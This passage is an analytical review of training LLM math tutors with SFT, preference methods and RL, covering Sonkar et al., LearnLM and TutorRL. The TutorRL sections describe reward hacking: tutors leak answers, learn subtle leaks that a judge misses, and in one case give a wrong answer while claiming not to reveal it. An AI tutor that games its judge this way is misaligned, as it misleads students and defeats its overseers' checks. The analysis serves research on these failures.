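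After SFT, Llama chose the same labels as GPT-4 in 64% of cases, and DPO raised this to 77%. Mistral rose from 65% to 74%, and Zephyr from 23% to 73%. Llama's accuracy after SFT also fell from 75% to 60% by the eighth round of a conversation, while the preference-trained versions stayed at around 75%. These gains probably overstate the benefit of preference training, because the preference-trained models learned from an extra 600 conversations. Zephyr's gain also mostly reflects how badly SFT worked on that model. Matching GPT-4's labels is only an indirect measure of teaching.

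In a second, more informative test, Sonkar and colleagues took points where the tutor had given its first hint and had GPT-4 write a reply that gave the solution instead. They then measured each reply's perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Model | Hint | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| Llama after SFT | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| Llama after DPO | 1.70 | 2.45 |
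| Mistral before training | 2.11 | 2.06 |
| Mistral after SFT | 2.06 | 5.51 |
| Mistral after DPO | 1.86 | 5.49 |

Before training, neither Llama nor Mistral was much more likely to give hints than solutions. SFT made solutions much less likely, and DPO then made hints slightly more likely while hardly affecting solutions. Zephyr was the only model for which DPO made solutions clearly less likely than SFT had. Sonkar and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that preference methods are superior, but for Llama and Mistral, most of the change came from SFT.

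More recent results are also mixed. For *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) created preference pairs by making good replies worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a reply to a student's wrong solution, and GPT-4.1 produced five versions, each weaker in one respect: factual accuracy, noticing the mistake, addressing the student's misunderstanding, withholding the answer, or clarity. This produced 29,390 pairs. The versions meant to be unclear were often harmless paraphrases, so the team gave those pairs half the weight.

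The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and gave it the correct solution and told it whether the student was right. Its replies were factually correct 59.7% of the time after SFT and 60.1% after DPO. The model often copied the wrong number from the problem or the student's work, so the team added 20,000 pairs in which the rejected reply had altered numbers, and accuracy rose to 70.1%. DPO reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, from 84% to 67%.

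In a small test that allowed ties, human evaluators preferred the final Qwen model to its SFT version in 35% of comparisons and to GPT-5 in 54%. Their most common reason for rejecting GPT-5's reply was that it revealed the final answer. Preference training can correct a specific fault when the preference pairs isolate it, but it doesn't reliably improve on SFT overall.

### When a good question pays off later

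Scoring only the student's next message can also undervalue a question that helps the student later, and better pairs of single replies can't solve this problem. Suppose the tutor in the jacket example asks, "20% of which price?" A student who added 20% of 80 will probably answer "the sale price", which is wrong. The tutor now knows what the student has misunderstood and can ask what the shop took the discount from. Three turns later, the student may understand why the answer is 100 and be able to solve other discount problems.

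Suppose the student has a 25% chance of sending a correct next message after this question and a 90% chance after "what is 80 divided by 0.8?" Suppose also that the student's chance of later solving a new discount problem alone is 60% after the first question and 30% after the second. LLMKT's prediction would favor the second question because it doesn't count later success. The rubric helps only if GPT-4o recognizes the first question's value in advance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* makes the same criticism, warning that the best tutor for a single turn may give away answers.

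The human teachers in MathDial have a predicted success of only 0.45, lower than GPT-4o's, yet most of their simulated students eventually reached the right answer. Scarlatos and colleagues didn't test their tutor over whole conversations, so it isn't clear whether its higher score would lead to more students solving the problem.

A developer could instead continue the conversation from each possible reply and see how it ends. This takes a lot of computation, since four replies to each of 3,080 student messages, with eight continuations per reply, would require 98,560 simulated conversations. The results would also be noisy, because five successes out of eight is only weak evidence that a reply is better than one with four.

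*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between scoring individual replies and scoring later outcomes. Reply scores are easy for a model to learn from but also easy to exploit. Later outcomes reflect student learning more closely, but they are noisy and depend on the simulated student. The paper cites a 2026 method by Shi and colleagues that combines the two by basing preferences partly on how effective a reply is in simulated continuations.

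Another option is to compare whole conversations, but then every reply in the better conversation counts as better, including the weak ones. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried this with a small Qwen model, the gain in solve rate rose from 11 to 16 percentage points, but leakage rose from 29% to 36%.

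## LearnLM: mixing tutoring data into Gemini's training

The university teams each chose one description of a good tutor reply and trained their models to match it. Scarlatos and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4o the same rubric for every student and problem. Google also began with a fixed idea of good teaching in LearnLM-Tutor, which it presented in May 2024. By December it had given up on finding a single description, and it trained the next model, LearnLM, to teach however a teacher or developer asked.

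### LearnLM-Tutor

Jurenka and colleagues made LearnLM-Tutor by fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.0 on dialogues that showed the behavior they wanted. They had worked out with teachers and students that a tutor should explain step by step, be encouraging, ask questions to uncover misunderstandings, and let students find solutions themselves. They used only SFT, although they considered RL the most promising part of training a tutor.

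The team tried several sources of dialogue:

- Paid tutors and learners talked in a text chat. These conversations wandered off topic and varied in quality, and the final model didn't use them.
- Two language models played tutor and learner. When the learner model chose to make a mistake, the tutor model's prompt included that fact, so that it could find and correct the mistake. Researchers then filtered and edited the results.
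- Language models turned GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, into conversations. The collection's human-written solutions helped keep the mathematics correct.
- Teachers wrote a small number of "golden conversations", with some help from a model, to demonstrate all the desired behaviors. The final model's training gave these extra weight.
- A separate set covered safety in educational conversations.

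The examples with more human writing mostly helped with style, such as when to pause or encourage the student, while the more synthetic ones helped with substance, such as how to identify and correct a mistake.

The team compared LearnLM-Tutor with Gemini 1.0 prompted to act as a tutor. In 189 side-by-side comparisons, educators preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five criteria and had no preference on accuracy. When they rated each conversation against a longer rubric, the difference was statistically significant only for asking questions and giving the student chances to take part. Learners who tried one of the two tutors rated LearnLM-Tutor significantly higher on only one of seven questions, about how confident they felt applying what they had learned.

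An earlier version of the tutoring model, built on Google's older PaLM 2 model, had far outperformed PaLM 2 itself. When the team applied nearly the same training to Gemini 1.0, the lead over the prompted base model was much smaller. Google would have to repeat the fine-tuning for every new base model, and the benefit might shrink each time.

The other weakness was the fixed amount of guidance. Early versions asked users unnecessary questions, which slowed and frustrated them, so the team steered the model away from guiding. It was then rated better at asking questions appropriately but worse at not giving answers away too quickly. This is the assistance dilemma again, and a developer can't resolve it with one setting for everybody.

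### A different instruction for every conversation

After the May report, Google heard from schools, education companies and government agencies, and held more than 20 follow-up interviews. *LearnLM* (Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues, 2024) explains how this feedback changed the method. Good tutoring differs so much between ages, subjects, cultures and products that the right behavior in one setting can be wrong in another. Developers most wanted a model that would reliably follow their instructions, such as "do not give away the answer", even when a student tried to get around them. Fine-tuning a separate model for each product was too expensive, and the tuned models soon fell behind newer base models.

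Modi and colleagues therefore trained LearnLM for what they call pedagogical instruction following. Each training conversation begins with a system instruction that describes its teaching behavior, and the model learns to match its teaching to the instruction. The developer or teacher decides what the instruction contains.

Some instructions are hard constraints, such as a word limit, which a program can often check. Others are soft, such as using a motivating tone. Modi and colleagues count "do not reveal the answer" as a hard constraint, although researchers differ on which constraints are hard. Instructions about teaching tend to be long and hard to verify, which makes them hard for a model to follow.

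The instructions in the training data have to be specific. Suppose the data contains two conversations about the jacket. In one, the tutor asks what 96 francs would be after 20% off. In the other, the tutor explains that 80 francs is 80% of the original price. If both conversations begin with "You are a helpful math tutor", the model can't tell from the instruction which reply comes next. The best it can do is give each kind of reply a probability of 50%, for an average loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69, and it can do that without using the instruction.

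Suppose the first conversation begins with "Ask one question at a time and never state the price", and the second with "Correct mistakes with a short explanation". A model that uses the instruction can raise the probability of the right kind of reply to, say, 95%, which cuts the loss to 0.05. Training therefore teaches the model to use the instruction. Modi and colleagues call vague instructions counterproductive because the model learns to ignore any instruction that doesn't help it predict the tutor's replies. Such a model could later ignore a teacher's carefully written instructions too.

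### What the raters added

In the second stage, after SFT, the team again gave each conversation its own system instruction, and raters judged how well each of the model's replies followed it. The team trained a reward model on these judgments, then used RL to adjust LearnLM toward replies that the reward model scored highly.

This partly avoids raters' disagreement about what good teaching is, because whether a reply follows a given instruction is a narrower question. The instruction also lets the reward depend on the setting. Suppose one tutor reply asks the student to work out 20% off 96 francs, and another gives a worked example with different numbers: "A book costs 60 francs after 25% off. 60 is 75% of the original price, so the price was 80." The first reply should score higher if the instruction is to teach only by questions, and the second if it is to answer mistakes with a worked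 example. A reward model that applies a single standard of good teaching, such as Ped-RM, scores replies without such an instruction.

Modi and colleagues report that SFT improved instruction following somewhat and that RL was significantly more effective. They attribute this to the raters' judgments, which often captured subtle differences in how replies interpreted an instruction late in a long conversation. For example, an instruction to move on after three correct answers requires the tutor to keep count and decide whether a partly correct answer qualifies. Labels on the model's own replies can teach it which nearly correct attempts fail to follow the instruction.

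The explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no separate figures for SFT and RL. Sonkar and colleagues found almost the reverse for two small models, where most of the increase in the likelihood of hints relative to solutions came from SFT. But they were teaching one fixed pattern, which is probably easier to copy than the ability to follow thousands of different instructions.

The labels still cover one reply at a time, so they can't credit a question that pays off only several turns later.

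### Training alongside everything else

LearnLM-Tutor was fine-tuned after Gemini's ordinary training was complete. For LearnLM, which is based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the team instead mixed its tutoring data into the data for Gemini's own SFT, reward model and RL. The team calls this co-training.

Ordinary training data rewards a model for answering "What was the original price?" with 100 francs, while tutoring data rewards it for responding with a question. Co-training on both could easily have given the model conflicting examples, but the system instruction distinguishes the two cases, so the model can learn both behaviors and use each when appropriate.

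Mixing was also meant to prevent forgetting, where a model loses older abilities as it trains only on new material. Liu and colleagues had tried to protect SocraticLM's mathematics with a final round of ordinary problems. In co-training, the model continues to train on reasoning, factual accuracy, safety and image handling throughout. Google can also reuse the tutoring data to train the next Gemini model. The 2024 paper makes a good argument for co-training but doesn't compare it with separate fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how much forgetting co-training prevents.

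Gemini's default behavior therefore doesn't have to change. The tutoring examples always come with an instruction, so training on them is unlikely to make the model tutor a student who asks for the price of the jacket in an ordinary chat. Google's tutoring mode, Guided Learning, also relies on detailed system instructions, according to Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*.

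This approach is in some tension with the earlier report. Google had turned to training because nobody could write down everything a good tutor does, yet it now left much of that writing to teachers and developers. Perczel and colleagues point out that it did so while acknowledging the shortcomings of prompts. Training can make a model follow "offer hints as needed" more consistently, but that instruction doesn't specify when a student needs a hint. In practice, the raters decide this by accepting some hints and rejecting others, so the model probably still learns a shared idea of good teaching from their labels.

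### The December 2024 evaluation

To test LearnLM, Modi and colleagues wrote 49 scenarios based on requests from schools, companies and Google's own product teams. Each specifies a subject, a learner's personality and goals, an opening message, and a system instruction for the tutor. In one scenario, a student wants a quick fix for a Python program that should count the vowels and consonants in a sentence but misses capital vowels and counts punctuation as consonants. The tutor is instructed to guide the student without giving away code, and threatened with being fired if it writes too much. In another, a bored high school student has to prepare for a discussion of *Hamlet* and keeps changing the subject.

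People with advanced degrees and at least two years of tutoring experience played the learners. Each played a scenario twice, once with LearnLM and once with a competing model, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each conversation had to include at least five messages from each side. About three other experts with similar backgrounds then reviewed each pair of transcripts. They judged each tutor on 29 statements, then said which tutor was better. The statements included that the tutor doesn't give away answers too quickly and that it doesn't withhold information unproductively, so the rubric covered both sides of the assistance dilemma.

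The study produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments. LearnLM's replies averaged 174 words.

| Compared with | Reviewers' average preference for LearnLM | Preference of the experts who played learners | The other model's words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +31% | LearnLM | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11% | none of substance | 179 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +13% | none of substance | 130 |

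The percentages are average strengths of preference on a seven-point scale, not shares of comparisons won. If +100% means every reviewer called LearnLM "much better", then +31% is a little less than "slightly better" on average, and +11% is about a third of that. LearnLM also had the highest average in every rubric category, with its largest leads in encouraging active learning, getting students to think about their own thinking, and stimulating curiosity.

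The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative because Google adapted that model to make LearnLM. The +13% should therefore mostly reflect the tutoring data, while a lead over GPT-4o could come from any difference between the two companies' models. Even with its tutoring data, LearnLM wrote about a third more per turn than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and more than twice as much as the human tutors whose transcripts Perczel and colleagues studied.

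The experts who talked to the tutors were less impressed with LearnLM than those who read the transcripts. They preferred it to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and either of the other two models. Modi and colleagues sorted 203 of the experts' written explanations by theme, counting both praise and complaints.

| Theme of the explanation | Among 94 who preferred LearnLM | Among 80 who preferred the other model |
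|---|---|---|
| Whether the tutor gives away answers | 34% | 19% |
| Whether it challenges the learner | 33% | 16% |
| Whether it stays on topic | 21% | 10% |
| Conversation style | 32% | 36% |
| Amount of information | 20% | 25% |
| Clarity | 16% | 20% |

LearnLM's supporters tended to say it made them work for the answer. But one participant found it "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed them, and another found it "a bit patronizing".

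A smaller study of medical topics found a similar split. Eighteen medical students held 290 conversations with LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nine physicians who teach reviewed them. The physicians preferred LearnLM's teaching by 6.1% on the rating scale. The students' average ratings also favored LearnLM, though not decisively, with the largest difference in how enjoyable it was.

This difference has at least two possible explanations. Learners may undervalue a tutor that makes them work, in which case the reviewers are the better judges. Or the reviewers may have favored behavior that looks like good teaching whether or not it helps students learn, especially since they had just completed a 29-item rubric describing it. We can't tell which explanation is right because the study didn't measure learning. Modi and colleagues concede that it is unclear how well their ratings correspond to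 better outcomes for students.

### Into Gemini 2.5

Google had added some of the tutoring data to Gemini 2.0 by December 2024. Gomes announced in *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini* (May 2025) that the company was "infusing LearnLM directly into Gemini 2.5" and called the result the world's leading model for learning. That claim is based on a second evaluation, *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, 2025).

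An arena is a test in which people pick the better of two unnamed models. The best-known example, Chatbot Arena, sends the same message to both models at every turn, so a tutor can't lead the conversation in its own direction. In Google's version, each participant completed a whole conversation with one model and then another with the second model. The study again used 49 scenarios and separate groups of role-players and reviewers. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then running in the ChatGPT app.

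The 189 role-players produced 1,333 pairs of conversations, and 206 experts assessed them. Excluding ties, the experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of comparisons. The team also used mathematics chats from the education organization Khan Academy to test whether each model could recognize correct and incorrect student work.

| Model | Comparisons in which experts judged Gemini 2.5 Pro the better tutor | Accuracy in judging student work | Accuracy when the student was wrong |
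|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 87.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| o3 | 74% | 83.0% | 77.1% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 61% | 79.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82% | 78.4% | 66.3% |

To rank the models, the team fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s. The probability that experts prefer model i to model j is then

P(i over j) = e^(sᵢ) / ( e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ) )

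A 61% preference corresponds to a difference in strength of about 0.45, and an 82% preference to about 1.5. ChatGPT-4o came second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 tied for third, and the older GPT-4o came last. The published figures suggest that every comparison included Gemini 2.5 Pro, since multiplying 49 scenarios by four other models and an average of 6.8 participants gives the total of 1,333. If so, the order of the other models depends only on how each did against Gemini, and no expert compared Claude with ChatGPT-4o directly.

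ChatGPT-4o came closest to Gemini as a tutor but ranked only fourth at judging student work, which suggests that experts judge tutors on much more than whether they catch mistakes. Claude was slightly more accurate than Gemini on wrong answers. The differences among the leading models were small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro itself graded whether each reply correctly identified the mistake, so this test adds little support to Google's claim.

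The role-players and the reviewers disagreed again, this time about which model better helped the role-players reach their learning goal. The role-players ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equal, but experts who read the same conversations ranked Gemini clearly first. One participant wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor. The LearnLM Team argues that what students find helpful in the moment often differs from what teaches them well.

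The team also doubts that a model should simply imitate human teaching. Socratic questioning works partly because students trust and respect their teacher. Students tend to treat a chatbot as a service, so they may look for a shortcut when they would have kept trying for a person. This is a problem for any method that trains a model to tutor like a human, and the team suggests that AI tutors may need their own teaching techniques.

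The arena provides weaker evidence about tutor training than the 2024 evaluation did, because it had no version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the LearnLM data. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also far more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so some of its lead could come from better general reasoning or better general instruction following. The result supports the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the tutor these experts preferred in May 2025, but it doesn't show how much of that preference came from the tutoring data.

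### What Google says about its 2026 models

LearnLM no longer exists as a separate model. Google has removed it from the list in AI Studio, its site for developers, and built its capabilities into Gemini from the 2.5 series onward, according to its developer documentation, last updated in April 2026. Google calls LearnLM the foundation of all its AI learning tools on its education policy page.

These statements don't explain how Google trains its newer models to teach. The company's LearnLM page still relies on the 2024 evaluation, the 2025 arena and a classroom trial in the UK, all of which predate Gemini 3. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), which announced in November that Guided Learning was coming to Google Search and Google Classroom, covers products and school controls. These accounts don't show whether Google collects new instructions and ratings for each model,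 reuses the old ones, or now gets most of the benefit from better instruction following in general.

Outside testers can't fill this gap without access to a version of the model trained without the tutoring data. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for educational AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.5 out of 3 for Socratic teaching, compared with 1.0 for GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model. It presents this as proof that LearnLM's training works. But the test had only five questions, and the two models differ in many other ways. A third model, with only eight billion parameters but access to course material, scored 2.2, so specialized training isn't the only possible explanation for a high score.

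The 2024 paper also leaves out most of what another developer would need to repeat the work. It doesn't give the number of training conversations, the share of tutoring data in Gemini's mix, how often raters agreed, or how accurately the reward model predicted their labels. The arena study refers readers to Gemini 2.5's technical report for training details.

Google's staff also wrote the evaluation scenarios, developed the rubrics with outside advice, and analyzed the results. Hiding the models' names and recruiting outside experts protect against some kinds of bias, but not against a test that resembles the training. Google trained LearnLM on the kinds of instruction that developers commonly use, then tested it in scenarios based on what developers and schools had asked for. This gives LearnLM an advantage over models whose developers had other uses in mind. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues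 later provided a more independent check by including LearnLM in their own tests of whether a tutor raises a simulated student's solve rate.

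## TutorRL: reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaked answers

LearnLM's raters judged one reply at a time. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) instead tested whether the student could solve the problem after the whole conversation. Rewarding the tutor only for the student's success would teach it to give the answer away, so they subtracted a penalty whenever a model judge objected to the tutoring. The method needs no human ratings or example dialogues, only mathematics problems with known answers. The name TutorRL comes from two models the team released under the account name eth-nlped, *TutorRL-7B* and *TutorRL-7B-think*, the second of which plans its replies.

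### A training conversation

The tutor starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose parameters never change. The problems come from Big-Math, a public collection. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept problems that have a single numerical answer and that the student solves in 1% to 60% of attempts. They used 10,000 for training and 500 for testing.

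Without help, the student model solves about 25% of these problems and the untrained tutor about 66%. The tutor's instruction contains the problem but not the solution. Unlike MathDial's teachers, who always had the solution, this tutor has to teach many problems it can't reliably solve.

About half of the conversations begin with the student's attempt, which may be right, wrong or partly right. The tutor opens the others. The tutor's system prompt tells it never to reveal the answer and to keep its replies short. The student's prompt tells it to cooperate and let the tutor guide it, because a scored test will follow. The two models share up to 16 turns, so the tutor gets about eight replies. Only the tutor can end the conversation early.

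The student model then reads the whole conversation and writes eight complete solutions to the same problem. The share with the correct final answer is r_sol, the solve rate after tutoring.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as the tutor, judges the conversation under two prompts. Under the leakage prompt, the judge rejects a tutor who gives the full answer at the start, reveals all the key steps in one message, or works through the solution without involving the student. The tutor may confirm correct reasoning and explain more when the student is stuck. The helpfulness prompt is mostly about style. It calls for short, natural messages in English, with the student doing most of the talking. Neither prompt includes the correct answer or instructs the judge to check the tutor's mathematics.

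Each prompt runs twice, and the conversation passes only if all four verdicts accept it. This is a strict rule for a noisy judge. If each verdict had an independent 90% chance of accepting a good conversation, about a third of good conversations would fail.

### The reward, and when leaking pays

The reward for a conversation is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

where r_ped is 1 if the conversation passes and 0 if it fails, and λ is a penalty that the developer chooses. A conversation that passes earns its solve rate, while one that fails earns its solve rate minus λ. There are also small rewards for format, such as 0.1 for ending the conversation before the turn limit.

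Suppose the tutor has two conversations about the jacket. The judge rejects the first, in which the tutor states that the price was 100 francs, even though the student then gets six of eight solutions right. It accepts the second, in which the tutor only asks guiding questions and the student gets three of eight right.

| Conversation | Solve rate | Reward with λ = 0.25 | Reward with λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
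| Leaking | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Guiding | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With the smaller penalty, the leaking conversation still earns more. If s_L is the solve rate after leaking and s_G the solve rate after guiding, leaking pays when s_L − λ > s_G, which is the same as

s_L − s_G > λ

The advantage here is 0.375, so a penalty of 0.25 is too small and one of 0.75 is large enough. Solve rates lie between 0 and 1, so leaking can never increase the reward if λ is at least 1 and the judge always catches it.

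The judge won't always catch it. Let q_L be the probability that the judge rejects a leaking conversation and q_G the probability that it rejects a guiding one. The average rewards are then s_L − λq_L and s_G − λq_G, and leaking pays when

s_L − s_G > λ × (q_L − q_G)

If the judge rejects a subtle leak half the time and good guidance 10% of the time, a penalty of 0.75 deters leaking only when the advantage of leaking is below 0.30. The tutor in the example would earn more reward by leaking subtly, provided the student's solve rate stayed at 0.75. Training with this reward therefore pushes the tutor toward leaks that the judge tends to miss.

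The team also tried a "hard" version, in which a conversation that fails always earns −λ, whatever the solve rate. A conversation that passes earns at least 0, so one with a leak that the judge catches always earns less than one that passes, even if the penalty is small. With λ at 0.25, the leaking conversation about the jacket would earn −0.25 instead of 0.50.

### Comparing eight conversations

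A reward of 0.375 means little by itself, because it would be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, handles this by comparing conversations about the same problem. The tutor holds eight separate conversations, which differ because both models choose their words partly at random. Each conversation then gets an advantage,

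Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training raises the probability of every word the tutor wrote in that conversation if Aᵢ is positive and lowers it if Aᵢ is negative. It ignores the student's words. Older algorithms train another large model to predict how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. GRPO also removes the benefit of moving a word's probability past a set limit in a single update, and adds a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

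Suppose that four of the eight jacket conversations leak and four guide, with the same solve rates as before. With λ at 0.25, the leaking conversations get a reward of 0.50 and the guiding ones 0.375, so the mean is 0.4375 and the standard deviation is 0.0625. The leaking conversations therefore get an advantage of +1 and the guiding ones −1, and the tutor learns to leak. With λ at 0.75, the signs swap. Because each reward is compared with the group's mean, subtracting the student's solve rate before tutoring from all eight rewards would not change the advantages, so the reward can leave it out.

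The penalty fails to discourage leaking when all eight conversations leak. It lowers every reward equally, so it cancels out however large it is, and training favors the leaking conversation that scored best on the rest of the reward. In the hard version, all eight would earn −λ, so every advantage would be zero and the tutor would learn nothing from that problem.

Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, it gives larger advantages to problems on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Suppose all eight conversations pass, seven have a solve rate of 0, and the eighth has a solve rate of 1/8, which could be a lucky guess. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if the student had solved the problem every time. Such groups are probably common, because TutorRL's training problems are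 mostly ones that the student rarely solves alone.

GRPO also gives each of the tutor's replies in a conversation the same advantage, so a vague question in a successful conversation gets as much credit as the question that helped. Over many conversations this should partly even out, because vague questions will also appear in failed conversations. Preference training on whole conversations has the same problem, but it uses a fixed set of dialogues. GRPO samples each new group from the current tutor, so the training data include the mistakes the tutor still makes.

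One run took about 48 hours on four A100 GPUs and cost roughly $400. It covered about a fifth of the training problems, which came to about 16,000 conversations.

### What the penalty changed

For the test, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured leakage with Gemma3-27B, a Google model, so that a tutor couldn't score well just by exploiting the biases of the judge used in training. Ped-RM wasn't used in training either.

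| Version of the tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Leakage | Ped-RM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Hard, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Hard, λ = 1.0, no reward for solving | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave the solution away in nine out of ten conversations, although its instruction forbade this. A penalty of λ = 0.5 removed most of the leakage and lowered the gain by about five points. Raising λ to 1.5 reduced leakage to 5.4% of conversations, but the gain was 15 points lower than with no penalty.

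The results don't change steadily as λ increases. Leakage rose from 10.6% to 18.4% when λ went from 0.75 to 1.0, and the tutor trained with 1.25 beat the one trained with 1.0 on all three measures. With 500 test problems, a difference of nearly eight points in leakage is unlikely to be due to chance in the test, so it probably reflects variation between training runs. The team warns that simulated conversations add variance and can make training unstable. A developer can use λ to choose between a tutor that gives answers and one that mostly guides, but these results don't support choosing 0.75 over 1.25 with any confidence.

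A higher penalty may also make it harder to learn which guidance works. Suppose four conversations fail the judge's check with a solve rate of 0.75, two pass with 0.5 and two pass with 0.25. With λ at 0.75, the passing conversations with the higher solve rate have an advantage 1.2 above the other passing ones. With λ at 1.5, the larger penalty raises the standard deviation, which shrinks this difference to 0.44. The tutor then learns mostly how to satisfy the judge and less about how to help the student.

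The last row of the table is an extreme case of this. When the team removed the solve rate from the hard version's reward, leaving only the judge's approval to train on, the tutor's gain fell to 7.6 points, less than the untrained model's 11.3.

### TutorRL and other tutors

The team ran the same test on other models.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Leakage | Ped-RM score |
|---|---|---|---|
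| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| The same model after SFT | 8.9 | 36.0% | −0.3 |
| The same model after multi-turn preference training | 16.4 | 35.6% | 0.2 |
| SocraticLM | 15.9 | 40.4% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6% | −1.5 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6% | 5.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

SFT and preference training are the fairest comparisons with RL because they started from the same model and used the same kind of simulated conversation. The team generated about 24,000 conversations for them, more than RL used, and SFT imitated only the accepted ones. SFT still made the tutor leak more often and help less. This favors training on the tutor's current conversations, though the team tried only one set of training settings for each method.

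SFT looks much better on MathTutorBench, which scores single replies. When the models were prompted only briefly to act as a teacher, the SFT model's replies outscored the human teacher's 64% of the time, compared with 57% for the RL tutor with λ at 1.25 and 37% for the untrained model. With the detailed tutoring rules, the RL tutor scored higher, at 72% compared with 58% for the SFT model. A model can evidently write a good next reply and still give away the solution before the conversation ends.

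SocraticLM's 40.4% is surprising because a dean was meant to remove leaks from its training dialogues. The tested version used a Qwen mathematics model instead of the original ChatGLM. The result fits the concern that a tutor trained by imitation drifts once it has to continue from its own replies, but there may be other causes. For example, the test problems were much harder than the primary-school problems it trained on.

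Some of each gain could come from the student copying leaked answers, but the leak rate limits how much. A conversation can raise the student's solve rate by at most 100 points, so for the tutor with λ at 0.75, the 10.6% of conversations that leaked can account for at most 10.6 of the 25.3 points. At least 14.7 points must come from conversations that the test judge accepted. The same subtraction leaves at least 15.8 points for λ at 1.5 and 3.4 for LearnLM 2.0 Flash. For GPT-4o, the untrained Qwen model and SocraticLM, leaking conversations could account for the entire gain, though they probably don't.

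This is the study's best evidence that RL taught the tutor to do something other than give students the answer, but it depends on what the judge counts as a leak. Macina and colleagues, who also count making the remaining work trivial, later found leakage in 83% of TutorRL-7B's conversations, compared with 93% for the untrained model.

LearnLM has the opposite profile, with the best Ped-RM scores and hardly any gain. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that its training penalizes leaks too heavily for it to help students who need direct guidance. The test may also contribute to the low gain. Google trained LearnLM to follow teaching instructions closely, so an instruction never to reveal the answer leaves it few ways to help a student who is stuck, and eight replies may be too few for a patient tutor on a hard problem. LearnLM might have behaved differently with another instruction, so the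 table doesn't establish that TutorRL is the better tutor.

### Shortcuts and wrong answers

Under weak penalties, the tutor learned the behavior that the reward favored. In one published conversation with λ at 0, the problem asks for the sum of all values of x that satisfy

(x² − 5x + 5)^(x² + 4x − 60) = 1

A power can equal 1 for three different reasons, and finding them is most of the challenge. In its first message, the tutor greets the student, lists all three, solves each case and gives the final answer, 3.

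The tutor may also take a less obvious shortcut by asking a question such as "2+3=?", which leaves the student only the last calculation, like the question about 80 divided by 0.8. A judge that only checks for a stated answer could easily accept this, and the student's next solution will probably be correct.

The team's example of good tutoring, from the version with λ at 0.75, has a more serious fault, because the tutor gives a wrong answer. In the problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9, and the student must find what the result should have been. The number entered was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor begins reasonably by asking what the 9 tells the student. It then says that the original number must be 9², asks for the value of 9², and declares that 81 is the answer to the whole problem. It adds that it isn't giving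 the answer away, asks the question again, and congratulates the student on replying 81.

The tutor told the student the answer, 81, and it was wrong. A judge without the correct solution can miss this error, especially when the conversation sounds like good teaching. The solve rate gives some protection because a student who repeats 81 earns nothing. But if the other conversations about that problem also end on 81, the group comparison has no better example to reinforce. DeepSeek V3, which the team presents as a bad tutor on the same problem, did all the work for the student but reached the correct answer, 6,561.

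### Letting the tutor plan

The team also trained versions of the tutor that write a plan before each reply, between markers that hide it from the student. In one example, the student has to find the smallest m for which x² + y² ≤ m holds for every roll of two dice. The correct answer is 6² + 6², or 72, but the student answers 37. In its plan, the tutor notes that the student has mistaken the greatest distance from the origin. In its visible reply, it only asks the student to check that distance again.

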